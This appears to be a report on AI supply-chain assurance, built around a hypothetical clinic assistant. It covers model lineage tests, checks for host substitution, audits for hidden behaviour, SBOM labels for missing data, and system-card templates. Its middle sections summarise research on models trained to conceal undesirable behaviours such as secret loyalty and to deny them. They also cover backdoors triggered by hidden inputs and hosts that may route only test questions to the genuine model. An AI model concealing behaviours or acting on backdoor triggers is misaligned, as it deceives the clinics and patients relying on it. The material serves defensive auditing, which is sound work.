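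Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and it reported no matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because these samples are small, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% and the miss rate around 20%, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. These bounds may be too low, because several comparisons involved the same models.

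A similarity score means little without a baseline. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the typical range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They designed their own tool to report only that a model's weights are statistically consistent with a certain parent, and to give no verdict when the evidence is weak.

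If C rents a model without access to its weights, it can compare the model's outputs with those of a suspected parent instead. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random fragments of text to both models and count how often they continue with the same word or part of a word. They then check whether the two agree more often than the model agrees with any of several unrelated ones. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the models the method identified as derived really were, and it found 80 to 90% of all derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and the method assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the model's origin.

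Distillation is much harder to trace. The student shares no weights with the teacher, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot detect the connection. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which identifies related models by how they process requests they would refuse, reports that distillation weakens the resemblance. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the output probabilities of 32 models, including five that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on answers from its R1 model. It ranked the correct base model among its top two candidates for all five. But that base is the model DeepSeek started from. C already knows which model B started from and wants to know which model generated the data.

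### Checking which model answers

If C rents B's model from a host, C may also want to know whether the host really runs that model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial resellers that offer well-known models through network addresses called endpoints. They sent each endpoint questions chosen to tell models apart and compared the answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised.

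To test the reliability of such results, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three that ran the advertised model and three that secretly ran another. The question-based test wrongly flagged an endpoint running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. A second test, a statistical check of whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, raised false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

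A host can pass an identity test and still be unsafe to use. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed as the right model in the question-based test, although one was an unusually poor match. Yet on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was 83.82% through Google's own service and only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Checking only the model's identity would have missed this problem, so C should also repeat its medical tests on the service the clinics will use.

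Substitution is harder to catch when a host swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for ordinary differences in the host's settings and counts the answers that still look odd. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 US cents in fees. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In simulations where hosts sent 10% of requests to another model, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

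The audit did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up, with the host's default settings, it never caught a host that sent 10% of requests to the older release, and it caught only 7% of those that sent 25%. The audit also needs the advertised model's weights, so C could use it for an open-weight model like B's but not for a closed one like GPT or Claude.

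A pass applies only to the requests in the test. The host could change the model the next day, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest host might recognise common test questions and send only those to the right model. C could make either harder to get away with by mixing its checks with ordinary traffic and repeating them while the assistant is in use.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

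C could search for hidden behaviour instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up by chance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well such searches work. They trained each model to have one of 14 undesirable behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained it not to admit this when asked. An AI agent questioned each model and offered up to ten guesses about the behaviour.

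With ordinary conversation alone, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best additional tool, which has a second model write many openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. When they had used documents that describe the behaviour, the agent with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they had used example conversations and the stronger kind of concealment training, the tool gave little or no advantage. An auditor who doesn't know a model's training method therefore cannot tell which success rate applies.

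Real searches may go better or worse than this. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models might find more. But it also started with the information that there was something to find. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

Other tools look specifically for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the trigger made a model write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested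 had 14 billion parameters.

The scanner depends on the model revealing something about its backdoor without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter and found that only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, especially one that triggers complex behaviour.

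Error rates can also depend on training details that C does not know. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests for backdoors by examining how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Its original false alarm rate came only from models trained with one recipe. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment, but other unfamiliar recipes could cause errors that nobody has looked for.

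### What C still needs from upstream

C can answer some of its questions by testing, but can only narrow down the possible answers to others. The table shows what C could reasonably expect to learn by itself and what it would have to ask for.

| What C does not know | What C can learn from tests | What C needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether B's model descends from A's | Usually the right parent, if nobody has disguised it | The exact version of A's model |
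| Whether a host runs the right model | Most large substitutions, during the test | Notice of changes to the model or its settings |
| Whether earlier fine-tuning weakened the safeguards | Broad effects in the situations C tests | B's data and training method, to guide further tests |
| Whether contamination inflated the scores | Its own results on new, private questions | A's and B's checks for overlap in their published results |
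| Which model generated B's data | Very little | The generator's name, version and instructions |
| Whether the training data contained a backdoor | Some simple backdoors in smaller models | The source and version of each dataset |

The generator's name is probably the most useful thing C could ask B for, because B could supply it in one line and C has no good way to discover it. Dataset records are less conclusive, since the people who compiled them may not have known about poisoned documents either.

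Records can also make a test more powerful. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of ancestry that uses the order in which a developer's model saw its training examples. Developers usually shuffle the examples at random, and a model tends to remember the later ones better. If a second model also remembers the later examples from A's training better, that pattern is unlikely to have arisen by chance, and A can calculate the probability that it would. Only someone who has the training order can run this test, so C would need A's help.

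A record is useful only if C can trust it. B could list its base model, datasets, generator and training settings in a file, add a hash of the finished weights and sign the file digitally. C could then check that the file came from B, that nobody had altered it since and that it referred to the weights C had downloaded. The signature would make B answerable for a false statement, but it would not prove that B had listed everything or trained the model as described.

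If A published its data, code and settings, an outsider could in principle get stronger proof by repeating the training and comparing the results, but that could cost as much as the original training run. Zhang and colleagues mention proposals to verify which model a host is running by using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify the software inside them. These could show C that its host was running B's exact weights, but not how B had produced them.

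## How should a component inventory mark missing information?

Firm C knows which facts it needs from developer A and firm B. If A or B doesn't supply them, C has to record the gaps, and the component inventory, or SBOM, is the natural place to start.

An SBOM lists each software component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, along with an identifier for looking it up in databases. It also shows which components contain which others, and who compiled the list, when and with what tool. Companies use these lists mainly when someone finds a flaw in widely used code, because they can search their inventories for that code instead of examining every product they own.

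If the search finds nothing, the company concludes that the flaw does not affect it, but that conclusion is safe only if the inventory is complete. A component with nothing listed beneath it may contain no other components, or the inventory's author may not have looked. Blank fields are just as ambiguous, because a clinic can't tell whether B kept no record, C never asked, or C is withholding the answer.

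### From "known unknowns" to a general rule

In July 2021, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, published an early official answer in *The Minimum Elements for an SBOM*. The document required SBOM authors who did not list every dependency to mark "known unknowns", so that readers could distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies the author did not know. Readers were to assume that a list was incomplete unless its author stated otherwise.

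NTIA's rule covered only dependencies. A month earlier, the firm sFractal (2021) had recommended in a public comment that every component have its own completeness field, but NTIA relied on the existing dependency field. NTIA also asked readers to tolerate occasional errors because the practice was new, but not "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance".

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later took over the guidance. Its August 2025 draft, *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, asked authors to distinguish dependencies they did not know from those they had "purposefully redacted". The distinction still applied only to dependencies, and the instructions for other fields were inconsistent. Authors were to mark an unknown licence as unknown, but they could fill in an unknown version with the file's creation date, which a reader might mistake for a real version number.

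CISA published the final text, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with the support of 17 partner agencies. It extends the distinction to every field, so an SBOM author who omits information should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. CISA made the change because organisations had found the old "known unknowns" rule ambiguous.

| What is missing | 2021 | 2025 draft | 2026 |
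|---|---|---|---|
| Some dependencies | Mark "known unknowns" | Mark as unknown or redacted | Mark as unknown or withheld |
| Producer | No instruction | State that provenance is unknown | State that provenance is unknown |
| Version | No instruction | May give the file's creation date | State that it is unknown |
| Hash | Field recommended, not required | Give no hash if the file is unavailable | State that it is unknown |
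| Explanation for a gap in the list | Assume the list is incomplete | Assume the list is incomplete | No instruction |

The instruction on producers matters most for a component like the model that generated B's synthetic data. C knows that the model exists but can't name it or its maker. Under the 2026 guidance, an author who finds no clear indication of who produced a component should explicitly mark its provenance as unknown. An entry for an unnamed text generator of unknown provenance is much more useful to a clinic than no entry, because the clinic then knows there is something to ask about.

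CISA lets authors withhold information but wants them to give recipients a way to ask about redacted information that concerns security. Recipients may also consider an inventory incomplete if the author withholds "essential component data", though CISA does not define "essential". The identity of a base model should probably count, because a customer who does not know it cannot tell whether a newly discovered flaw in that model affects the product. If so, a customer could have rejected as incomplete an inventory of Cursor's Composer 2 that withheld the name of its base model, Kimi K2.5.

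It is still safer for readers to assume that a list is incomplete, although the 2026 text no longer includes that instruction. An author who follows the new rule leaves no unexplained gaps, but a reader usually can't tell from a blank whether the author followed it.

### What the G7 guidance adds for AI

A general SBOM has no field for training data or fine-tuning. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published guidance on what an SBOM for an AI system should add. It lists 50 elements in seven groups, and three of them cover much of what C does not know:

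- The *model description* includes the model's lineage, such as the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned or used for distillation.
- The *training properties* describe every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. A link to a model card is enough if the card has this information.
- The *dataset provenance* covers who created a dataset, where the data came from, and how people collected, filtered and labelled it. For synthetic data, it includes the method of generation.

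The guidance has no separate element for evaluation coverage. Its two performance elements are for security tests and operational figures such as uptime, so C would have to record elsewhere that A tested its model only in English.

The guidance tells authors to mark missing information as unknown for only four of the 50 elements: the inventory tool's version, the AI system's version, the model's version and the model's hash. It doesn't do so for lineage, training properties or dataset provenance. The four instructions closely match the wording of the general SBOM guidance, so the working group probably carried them over without writing equivalents for the new AI elements. As a result, they cover facts that C can easily find or compute if it has the model's files, but not the facts it is most likely to lack.

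### Does the general rule cover the AI fields?

CISA's rule on unknown and withheld information arguably fills this gap. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its elements as additions to the general ones, so an AI inventory should satisfy both sets. CISA applies its guidance to AI software and describes identifying unknown information as a practice throughout an inventory's life rather than a data field.

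The rule applies only when an author does not provide "information required for any of the data fields", and none of the 17 fields CISA lists concerns training. CISA says it is not adding elements for AI systems and refers readers to the G7 guidance. The G7 guidance also came before the rule. In May 2026, the only final version of the general guidance was the one from 2021, which covered only missing dependencies.

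Two other changes make it easier to leave out a model's history. CISA now allows authors to exclude files that are not code, which could include datasets and perhaps a model's weights. It has also narrowed the definition of a dependency, which in the 2025 draft could be a component from which another was "largely derived". The 2026 definition requires one component to be necessary for the other to operate. B's finished model runs without A's original file or the model that generated B's data, so neither is a dependency if the definition is read literally, even though both may have shaped how B's model behaves.

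However, a footnote in the 2026 guidance treats code copied from another project as a dependency and recommends recording it as a modified version of the original. A fine-tuned model is similar, so C could list A's model on the same basis. The G7 guidance also keeps the older definition, which includes derived components.

The two documents allow C to label a missing training record as unknown or withheld, but don't require it. Both are voluntary, although some laws make SBOMs compulsory. The simplest solution is for customers to ask for the labels. CISA advises organisations to cover SBOM practices in their contracts, and a clinic could add one sentence requiring C to explain every gap in the G7 elements the same way as a gap in the general ones.

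### How existing formats record absence

To follow the rule, an author needs a way to encode the answer. CISA names two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which handle missing information differently.

SPDX has two special values, NONE and NOASSERTION. In SPDX's *File information section*, NONE in a licence field means that the author has concluded there is no licence. SPDX's *Individual* entry for NONE adds that authors should use it only if they have enough evidence that no value exists. NOASSERTION can mean any of three things:

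- The author tried to find the answer but could not reach a reasonable conclusion.
- The author did not try.
- The author has intentionally provided no information.

NOASSERTION therefore uses one value for the cases that CISA wants authors to separate. If C wrote NOASSERTION for the licence of B's model, a clinic could not tell whether C did not know the licence or was withholding it. NOASSERTION is still better than a blank, because OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a draft from a standards organisation, treats it as a "known unknown" but tells readers to assume nothing from a missing licence entry.

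Not all software follows these definitions. CAST's *What does "NOASSERTION Undefined" imply?*, a help page for a tool that checks software licences, explains that the tool leaves a blank when it finds no licence and reports NOASSERTION when it finds one but cannot match it to any of the 360 it recognises. Someone who knows only the SPDX definitions could misread both.

SPDX also has fields for AI, but they do little to solve the problem. Its *AI* profile requires each AI package to have one declared licence and one concluded licence, but the profile's conformance rules do not mention training. The *informationAboutTraining* field can hold a description of the training data and methods, but it is free text with no codes for missing information. An author can write "B declined to name the generator" there, but a program that searches thousands of inventories for refusals would have to interpret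 the sentence.

In CycloneDX, an author can mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown, or as incomplete with only first-party or only third-party components included. According to a programming library's documentation on MetaCPAN, "unknown" usually means the author made a best effort but could not establish whether the list was complete. A separate value, "not specified", is for authors who make no statement about completeness.

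These statements help with the search described above, because a company that finds no match in a list marked "complete" has more reason to believe that a flaw does not affect it. But they describe a whole set of components rather than a single fact about one of them, and they do not explain why something is missing. If C marked the components of B's model as "incomplete", a clinic would not learn that the missing item was the generator, or that B had refused to name it.

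HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, has a list of codes called *null flavors* for explaining why a value is missing. The default in HL7's *NullFlavor* (2019) is "no information", which gives no reason. More specific codes include "not applicable", "unknown" and "masked", which means that the sender has the information but is not providing it. "Unknown" is further divided into codes such as "asked but unknown", for a patient who was asked and did not know, and "not asked".

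That list has no code for a patient who refuses to answer. A related list, HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), adds "asked but declined" and "not performed", the latter for a test that nobody carried out. It classifies a refusal as a type of "unknown", which makes sense because a patient may refuse whether or not they know the answer.

Arranging the codes in levels allows a simple program to treat "asked but declined" as "unknown", while a more sophisticated one can use the detail. An AI inventory could be arranged the same way, with CISA's two categories at the top and more specific labels beneath them.

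HL7 also warns that marking information as "masked" can itself breach confidentiality, because it reveals that the information exists. Similarly, if B's AI inventory marks the name of a generator as withheld, competitors could learn that B used one. B may sometimes have a good reason to keep even that secret, but then its customers won't know to ask about it.

### Which distinctions an AI record needs

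A separate label is worth having if it would change what a reader does. CISA's "unknown" category is too broad because it covers situations that call for different responses. If C has never asked B which model generated its data, a clinic can tell C to ask. If B has refused to answer, asking again may be pointless, and the clinic has to decide whether it can accept the gap. If B kept no record, nobody can supply the answer.

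CISA's category of "withheld" is too narrow for an AI supply chain, because it covers only what the inventory's author is withholding. If B knows the generator's name but keeps it secret, B's inventory would list the name as withheld. C, which does not have the name, would list it as unknown. A clinic that reads only C's inventory might conclude that nobody knows the name, even though B does.

The following labels would avoid these problems. They draw on the HL7 codes, with additions for information that comes from other companies.

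| Label | Meaning | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The item does not exist for this component | Nothing |
| Never recorded | The upstream developer has confirmed that it kept no record | Rely on tests, or choose another component |
| Not asked | The author lacks the information and has not requested it | Tell the author to ask |
| Asked, no answer | The author has sent a request and had no reply | Wait, or send a reminder |
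| Asked and refused | The upstream developer has declined to answer | Negotiate, or decide whether to accept the gap |
| Withheld by the author | The author has the information but does not disclose it | Ask the author, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement |
| Claimed but unverified | The author is repeating an answer that it has not checked | Check it, or judge how far to trust the source |

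C should use "never recorded" only if B confirms that it has no record, because C cannot infer this from silence. If B refuses to answer, C should record only the refusal, because B might be protecting a trade secret or might not want to admit that it lost track of which model it used.

"Claimed but unverified" applies to information that C has. Without this label, C's inventory could make a statement from B's model card look as reliable as a hash that C computed itself. The label also matters for inherited claims. For each one, C should name the developer that made the claim and the version that developer tested.

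If B confirms that it ran no safety tests, C could use HL7's "not performed" instead of "never recorded". "Never recorded" would be misleading because it suggests that B might have tested the model and lost the results.

### A record for the clinic assistant

The record below shows how C might use these labels. Like the rest of the example, the dates and replies are invented. C wrote to A and B on 3 November 2026 and completed the record on 1 December.

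| Item | What C has | Label | Source, or who was asked and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files of B's model and C's model | Both hashes | None needed | C computed them on 1 December |
| Base of B's model | A's model, June release | Claimed but unverified | B's model card |
| Datasets used by A | A general description | Asked and refused | A, asked 3 November, declined 10 November |
| Generator of B's synthetic data | Nothing | Asked and refused | B, asked 3 November, declined 17 November |
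| B's training settings | Nothing | Never recorded | B, asked 3 November, confirmed 17 November |
| B's safety tests | Nothing | Asked, no answer | B, asked 3 November, reminded 24 November |
| A's check for overlap between training and test data | Nothing | Not asked | Nobody yet |
| A's test of dangerous requests | The model refused them in English | Claimed but unverified | A's model card, about A's own version |
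| C's fine-tuning data | The full dataset | Withheld by the author | C's safety contact takes questions |
| Speech recognition | Nothing | Not applicable | The assistant handles only text |

If the inventory used only CISA's two categories, five of these entries would be marked "unknown": A's datasets, the generator, B's settings, B's tests and A's check for overlap. A clinic could not tell that C had forgotten to ask A about the overlap, or that B had answered two questions and ignored a third. B may have overlooked the question about its tests, but a clinic that sees the reminder date could reasonably ask B about them directly.

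The record also helps C decide what to test. C could check the claim about the base model by comparing weights, but the gap about the generator will remain unless B changes its mind.

C can store most of this in CycloneDX, an existing format that accepts name-value pairs for information that has no field of its own. C could add a pair such as "generator name: asked and refused". Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* also allows signed annotations, where C could note whom it asked and when, and has a section for how a component was made, including how a model was trained. But other companies' software would probably ignore C's labels unless the industry agreed on names for them.

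Inventory authors need to keep the dates current, because A may publish its datasets next year and a new version of B's model may come with a named generator. CISA recommends revising the inventory whenever its author learns new details about a component, and creating a new one for each version of the software. When C releases a new version, it should ask its unanswered questions again rather than just copy the old labels.

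### Do finer labels cost too much?

One objection is that people who already skip documentation will not fill in seven labels properly. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, time pressure kept many developers from documenting their models fully. If "unknown" is always an acceptable answer, many authors will choose it without looking for a better one.

Existing SBOMs suggest this is a real risk. Contributors to Tern, a tool that generates inventories in SPDX, estimated that the field for a package's concluded licence read NOASSERTION in 99.99% of cases. They proposed omitting the field when it had no useful value, to shorten the documents. An inventory that AMD published for a small Linux package gives two hashes for each of many files, but NOASSERTION for the copyright and licence fields.

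A program can compute a hash, but a person has to investigate or make a judgement to fill in the licence fields. A person also has to find out most of what C needs to know about its upstream models. If tools fill in these fields automatically, an AI inventory may consist mostly of the word "unknown", and readers will learn to ignore it.

A better default would be "not asked". It is accurate until somebody asks, so a tool can insert it without misleading anyone or giving the author undue credit for asking. The author would have to enter a name and a date to change it to "asked and refused" or "never recorded". An author could still send one vague email and claim to have asked, but the upstream developer could dispute a false entry, and a signed inventory would show who made the entry.

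The extra work is modest for a small supply chain. C's record took one message to A, and a message and a reminder to B. Doing this for every dependency of a large model would be unmanageable, given the number *Model Maps* found. Authors could reserve the dated labels for facts that might change a decision, such as the base model, the source of synthetic data and the safety tests, and use a simple "unknown" or "withheld" for the rest.

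A popular upstream developer has the opposite problem, because thousands of downstream firms might send it the same questions. It could answer them all by publishing its own labelled inventory. CISA lets authors link to another component's SBOM instead of copying its contents, if the recipient can open the linked SBOM. If B published an inventory that listed the generator's name as withheld, C could link to it, and the clinics would see B's own label.

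Even with finer labels, a dishonest author still has a reason to claim ignorance. CISA lets recipients treat an inventory as incomplete if the author withholds essential data, but has no such provision for essential data that the author does not know. A supplier with something to hide may therefore do better by writing "unknown", or by never asking. The 2021 guidance warned that willful ignorance was not acceptable, but the 2026 version omits that warning.

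Customers can correct this by judging how much a gap matters separately from why it exists. If a clinic needs to know the base model before it can use the assistant safely, it should not accept an inventory without that name, whether C is withholding the name, B refused to give it or nobody asked. The clinic should use the label only to decide whom to contact next.

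## How should a system card state what is unknown?

A clinic can learn from C's component inventory that B refused to name the model that generated its synthetic data, but not whether this matters to a patient who asks about a drug dose. C can explain that in its system card, which the clinic reads to decide whether to use the assistant and what for.

C has few published examples to follow, because in the 2025 AI Agent Index, no product that runs on another company's model had its own system card.

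### The parts of a useful statement

Many developers admit uncertainty only in a general disclaimer. Chae and colleagues give the example "may generate harmful content". That warning applies to every language model, so a clinic can't use it to compare two products or to decide which questions the assistant should leave to a nurse.

A statement about a specific gap is more useful if it has five parts, shown here for the missing name of B's generator:

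- **The missing fact:** C does not know which model generated B's synthetic data.
- **The reason:** B declined to name it on 17 November 2026.
- **The safety claim it affects:** C claims that the assistant answers questions about medicines safely, but the data may have passed on a habit that C's tests did not bring out.
- **What C did instead:** C ran 3,000 test conversations using the same instructions as in the clinics, and it does not let clinics change those instructions.
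- **What would change the conclusion:** C will reconsider if B names the generator, if someone finds a flaw in B's model, or if C changes the instructions.

Without the third part, the clinic would have to work out why a generator's name matters, which few clinics could do. Even if the fourth part is "nothing", it is worth stating because the clinic can then take its own precautions.

The fifth part states when the clinic should look at the card again. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting model results on tests related to chemical and biological weapons. They say developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this in advance.

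If C described every gap this way, few people would finish reading the card. Chae and colleagues cite research showing that compulsory notices, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform consumers, and they warn against overloading a template. C could limit the card to gaps that affect a safety claim and leave the rest in the inventory. But that would give C a reason to make fewer claims, so the card should also include a fixed list of hazards that C must address even if it makes no claims about them.

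### A template with questions about upstream models

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models, with a section on upstream influence that covers much of what C is missing. The developer names its base model and every other model that wrote training data, served as a teacher in distillation or rated answers, even if the developer copied no weights from it. The developer also states what each model influenced, such as abilities, style or refusals, and estimates what share of the training data came from it, if possible. If B had used this template, C would either have the generator's name or see that B had left it out.

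The template is less consistent about letting developers say that they don't know the answer. The question about synthetic training data has the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", but the questions about continued pre-training and merging (combining the weights of several models) have only "yes" and "no". C doesn't know whether A merged models, so it would have to guess or leave both boxes empty.

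The entry for the model that generated the data is marked "if known", so a developer can leave it blank without giving a reason. For several safety tests, the developer ticks a box if the test took place, so an empty box is as ambiguous as a blank field in an inventory. Only a few items, such as whether users can make the model reveal its hidden instructions, have a "not tested" option. The simplest fix would be to add "unknown" and "not tested" wherever they could apply, with the reason beside them.

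A checklist near the end covers "known unknowns", including the behaviour of proprietary upstream models, values or biases hidden in synthetic data, safety in other languages, and the use of tools. The list can remind a developer of gaps it might have overlooked. But almost any developer that used synthetic data could tick the box for hidden biases, so a reader would learn little more from the tick than from a general disclaimer. A tick for other languages doesn't show which languages the developer tested or which safety claims hold only in English.

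Other parts of the template leave room for specifics. Developers can state what they did not test, and under the instructions for synthetic data, they should be specific about what they cannot characterise. The sample wording there, for a model trained on text from sources including Gemini 3.5, warns that the model's values, style and safety behaviour may come from upstream and that nobody has fully verified them. This covers what is unknown and the behaviour it affects, but developers would still have to add what they did about the problem and what would change their assessment.

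The template also has a rule for *derivatives*, models made by modifying another model. A card's safety findings "apply only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card, and should mark which sections are still valid and which need new tests. Under this rule, C could not present A's refusal test as a finding about the assistant.

The recommended minimum after fine-tuning is only a spot-check of the main safety scenarios. By the rule of three, 30 requests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. The recommendation is also voluntary. Chae and colleagues propose a revised version of the Apache 2.0 licence that would require anyone who distributes a modified model to state in its model card that they changed it. B could comply without running any safety tests, although C would at least know that B had changed the model.

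### When a supplier will not answer

A system card can disclose a gap without making clear what anyone should do about it. Powell and Oswald (2024) pay more attention to this problem in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*. They wrote a system card template for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and academia and holding a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The template is for government bodies that buy AI systems, and ideally the buyer and supplier fill it in together.

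The supply-chain section begins with a map of who carried out each stage of the work, with a named contact at every organisation. It then covers the sources of the data, hardware, computing power and models, including earlier versions of each model. If a supplier is "unwilling or unable" to provide this information, the buyer can try to require it by contract. Otherwise, the buyer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Different people complete and assess the card, so whoever leaves a field blank does not decide whether the blank is acceptable.

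When information about a system's origins is inadequate, a buyer can add other evidence, such as reports from visits to the supplier or questionnaires about how the supplier collected its data. C could send B a similar questionnaire. Even if B won't name its generator, it may be willing to describe how it checked the generated text.

The template has two weaknesses for a case like C's. A supplier could reasonably think that its question about models that "feed into" the system excludes a model that only generated training data. It also has no separate entries for "unwilling" and "unable", although a contract can help only if the supplier has the information. Powell and Oswald leave open which gaps should rule a system out. For instance, they ask whether a supplier's failure to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag.

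A clinic also has less bargaining power than an intelligence agency, and suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant even with a government customer. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the framework's entry in the UK government's online collection of AI assurance techniques, lists this reluctance as a limitation.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest a compromise for information that a developer has good reason to keep secret. The developer leaves it out of the public report but shows it to an independent third party, which adds a statement to the report. B could show an auditor the generator's name and training records. The auditor could then confirm that the generator does not share a base model with A's model, without naming the generator. For C, this confirmation would be almost as useful as the name, because it would mean that a hidden trait was much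 less likely to have been transferred, though not impossible.

Newer guidance in the United States covers less of the system. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July 2026 by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), provides one template for datasets and one for models. They leave whole AI systems to future work because they consider documentation practices at that level less mature. An advocacy group had responded to an earlier outline by asking NIST for clearer guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, and the next version may be final.

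The general template for models has eight fields, but only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. The training and evaluation fields are optional, so a developer can comply without mentioning either or explaining the omission. A more detailed default profile adds requirements, but developers can modify or replace it.

The draft also lets anyone write a profile that makes optional fields compulsory for a particular use. An association of clinics could write one for medical models that requires a reason for every missing field. The profile could also cover the filters and instructions around a model, which Amironesei and Dunietz do not count as part of it.

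### Which version did anyone test?

C could truthfully write that A and C both tested for safety. A clinic might conclude that the two companies had checked the same things, when they had tested different models for different hazards. A table with a row for each hazard and a column for each version shows which versions were tested for which hazards.

Suppose A's model card says that A tested its model on dangerous requests, such as how to make a poison, only in English. C's 3,000 conversations were also in English and covered medicines and urgent symptoms. B has not replied to C's question about its tests.

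| Hazard | A's model | B's model | C's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with a dangerous request, in English | Tested | Unknown | Inherited from A |
| Recommends a dangerous drug dose, in English | Unknown | Unknown | Tested |
| Fails to recognise an emergency, in English | Unknown | Unknown | Tested |
| Any of the above, in Spanish | Not tested | Unknown | Not tested |
| Gives in to a user who keeps pressing | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |
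| Misbehaves when a hidden trigger appears | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

"Not tested" means the developer has confirmed that it did not run the test. "Unknown" means C has no information either way. C knows what it tested, so its own column should never contain "unknown".

The last column matters most to a clinic because it is the only one about the product the clinic would use. C has tested the assistant for just two of the six hazards. Nobody is known to have tested any version in Spanish, which a clinic could easily miss if it read two separate descriptions of English tests. B could fill in the whole middle column with one reply, but this would not change any entry in the last column to "tested". The reply would mainly help C work out where a problem began.

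The table can grow quickly, since five hazards, three languages and two kinds of instructions would make 30 rows. C should split a row only where it expects real use to differ, for example by the languages patients at its clinics speak.

A one-word entry also needs some detail behind it:

| Entry | What C should add |
|---|---|
| Tested | The version, the active safeguards, the number and choice of test cases, who judged the answers, and the result with its margin of uncertainty |
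| Inherited | Who tested which version and when, and what has changed since |
| Not tested | The reason, and any precaution C took instead |
| Unknown | Whom C asked and when, and any reply |

Most of the details for "tested" come from the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts. Developers should state whether the version they tested was identical to the one they released, which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get around them. C's conversations show how the complete assistant responds to ordinary patients, but not what happens if someone deliberately tries to bypass its filters.

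The standard is for chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to other subjects. It covers only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still meet it in full. For instance, if C's reviewers had no medical training, C would meet part of the standard by disclosing this, but its result would be very weak evidence.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on testers' expertise, who chose and paid them, and how much time and access they had. Of the 20 evaluation reports on leading models it examined, only seven gave information about access or resources, and only three covered how the organisation chose the testers, conflicts of interest or contracts. C should therefore disclose that its own staff ran the 3,000 conversations, since they have an interest in a favourable result.

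Both approaches give developers credit for admitting that they did not do something. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer that ran no comparison of test conditions can still get full credit by saying so and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues' scoring rules would likewise give full marks to a report that disclosed and justified a missing review. So "not tested, because we have no Spanish-speaking clinical reviewers" is a proper entry, and a clinic can learn from it what C would need to fix the gap.

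### When C can repeat an upstream claim

"Inherited" is the entry most likely to mislead, because it is based on a real test result. Staufer and colleagues recommend that testers state when their findings will become obsolete, for example after substantial fine-tuning, changes to the system's components or use in a new setting. None of the 20 reports they examined did this. All three changes happened after A's test: B and C fine-tuned the model, C added its own instructions, and clinics began using the assistant with patients.

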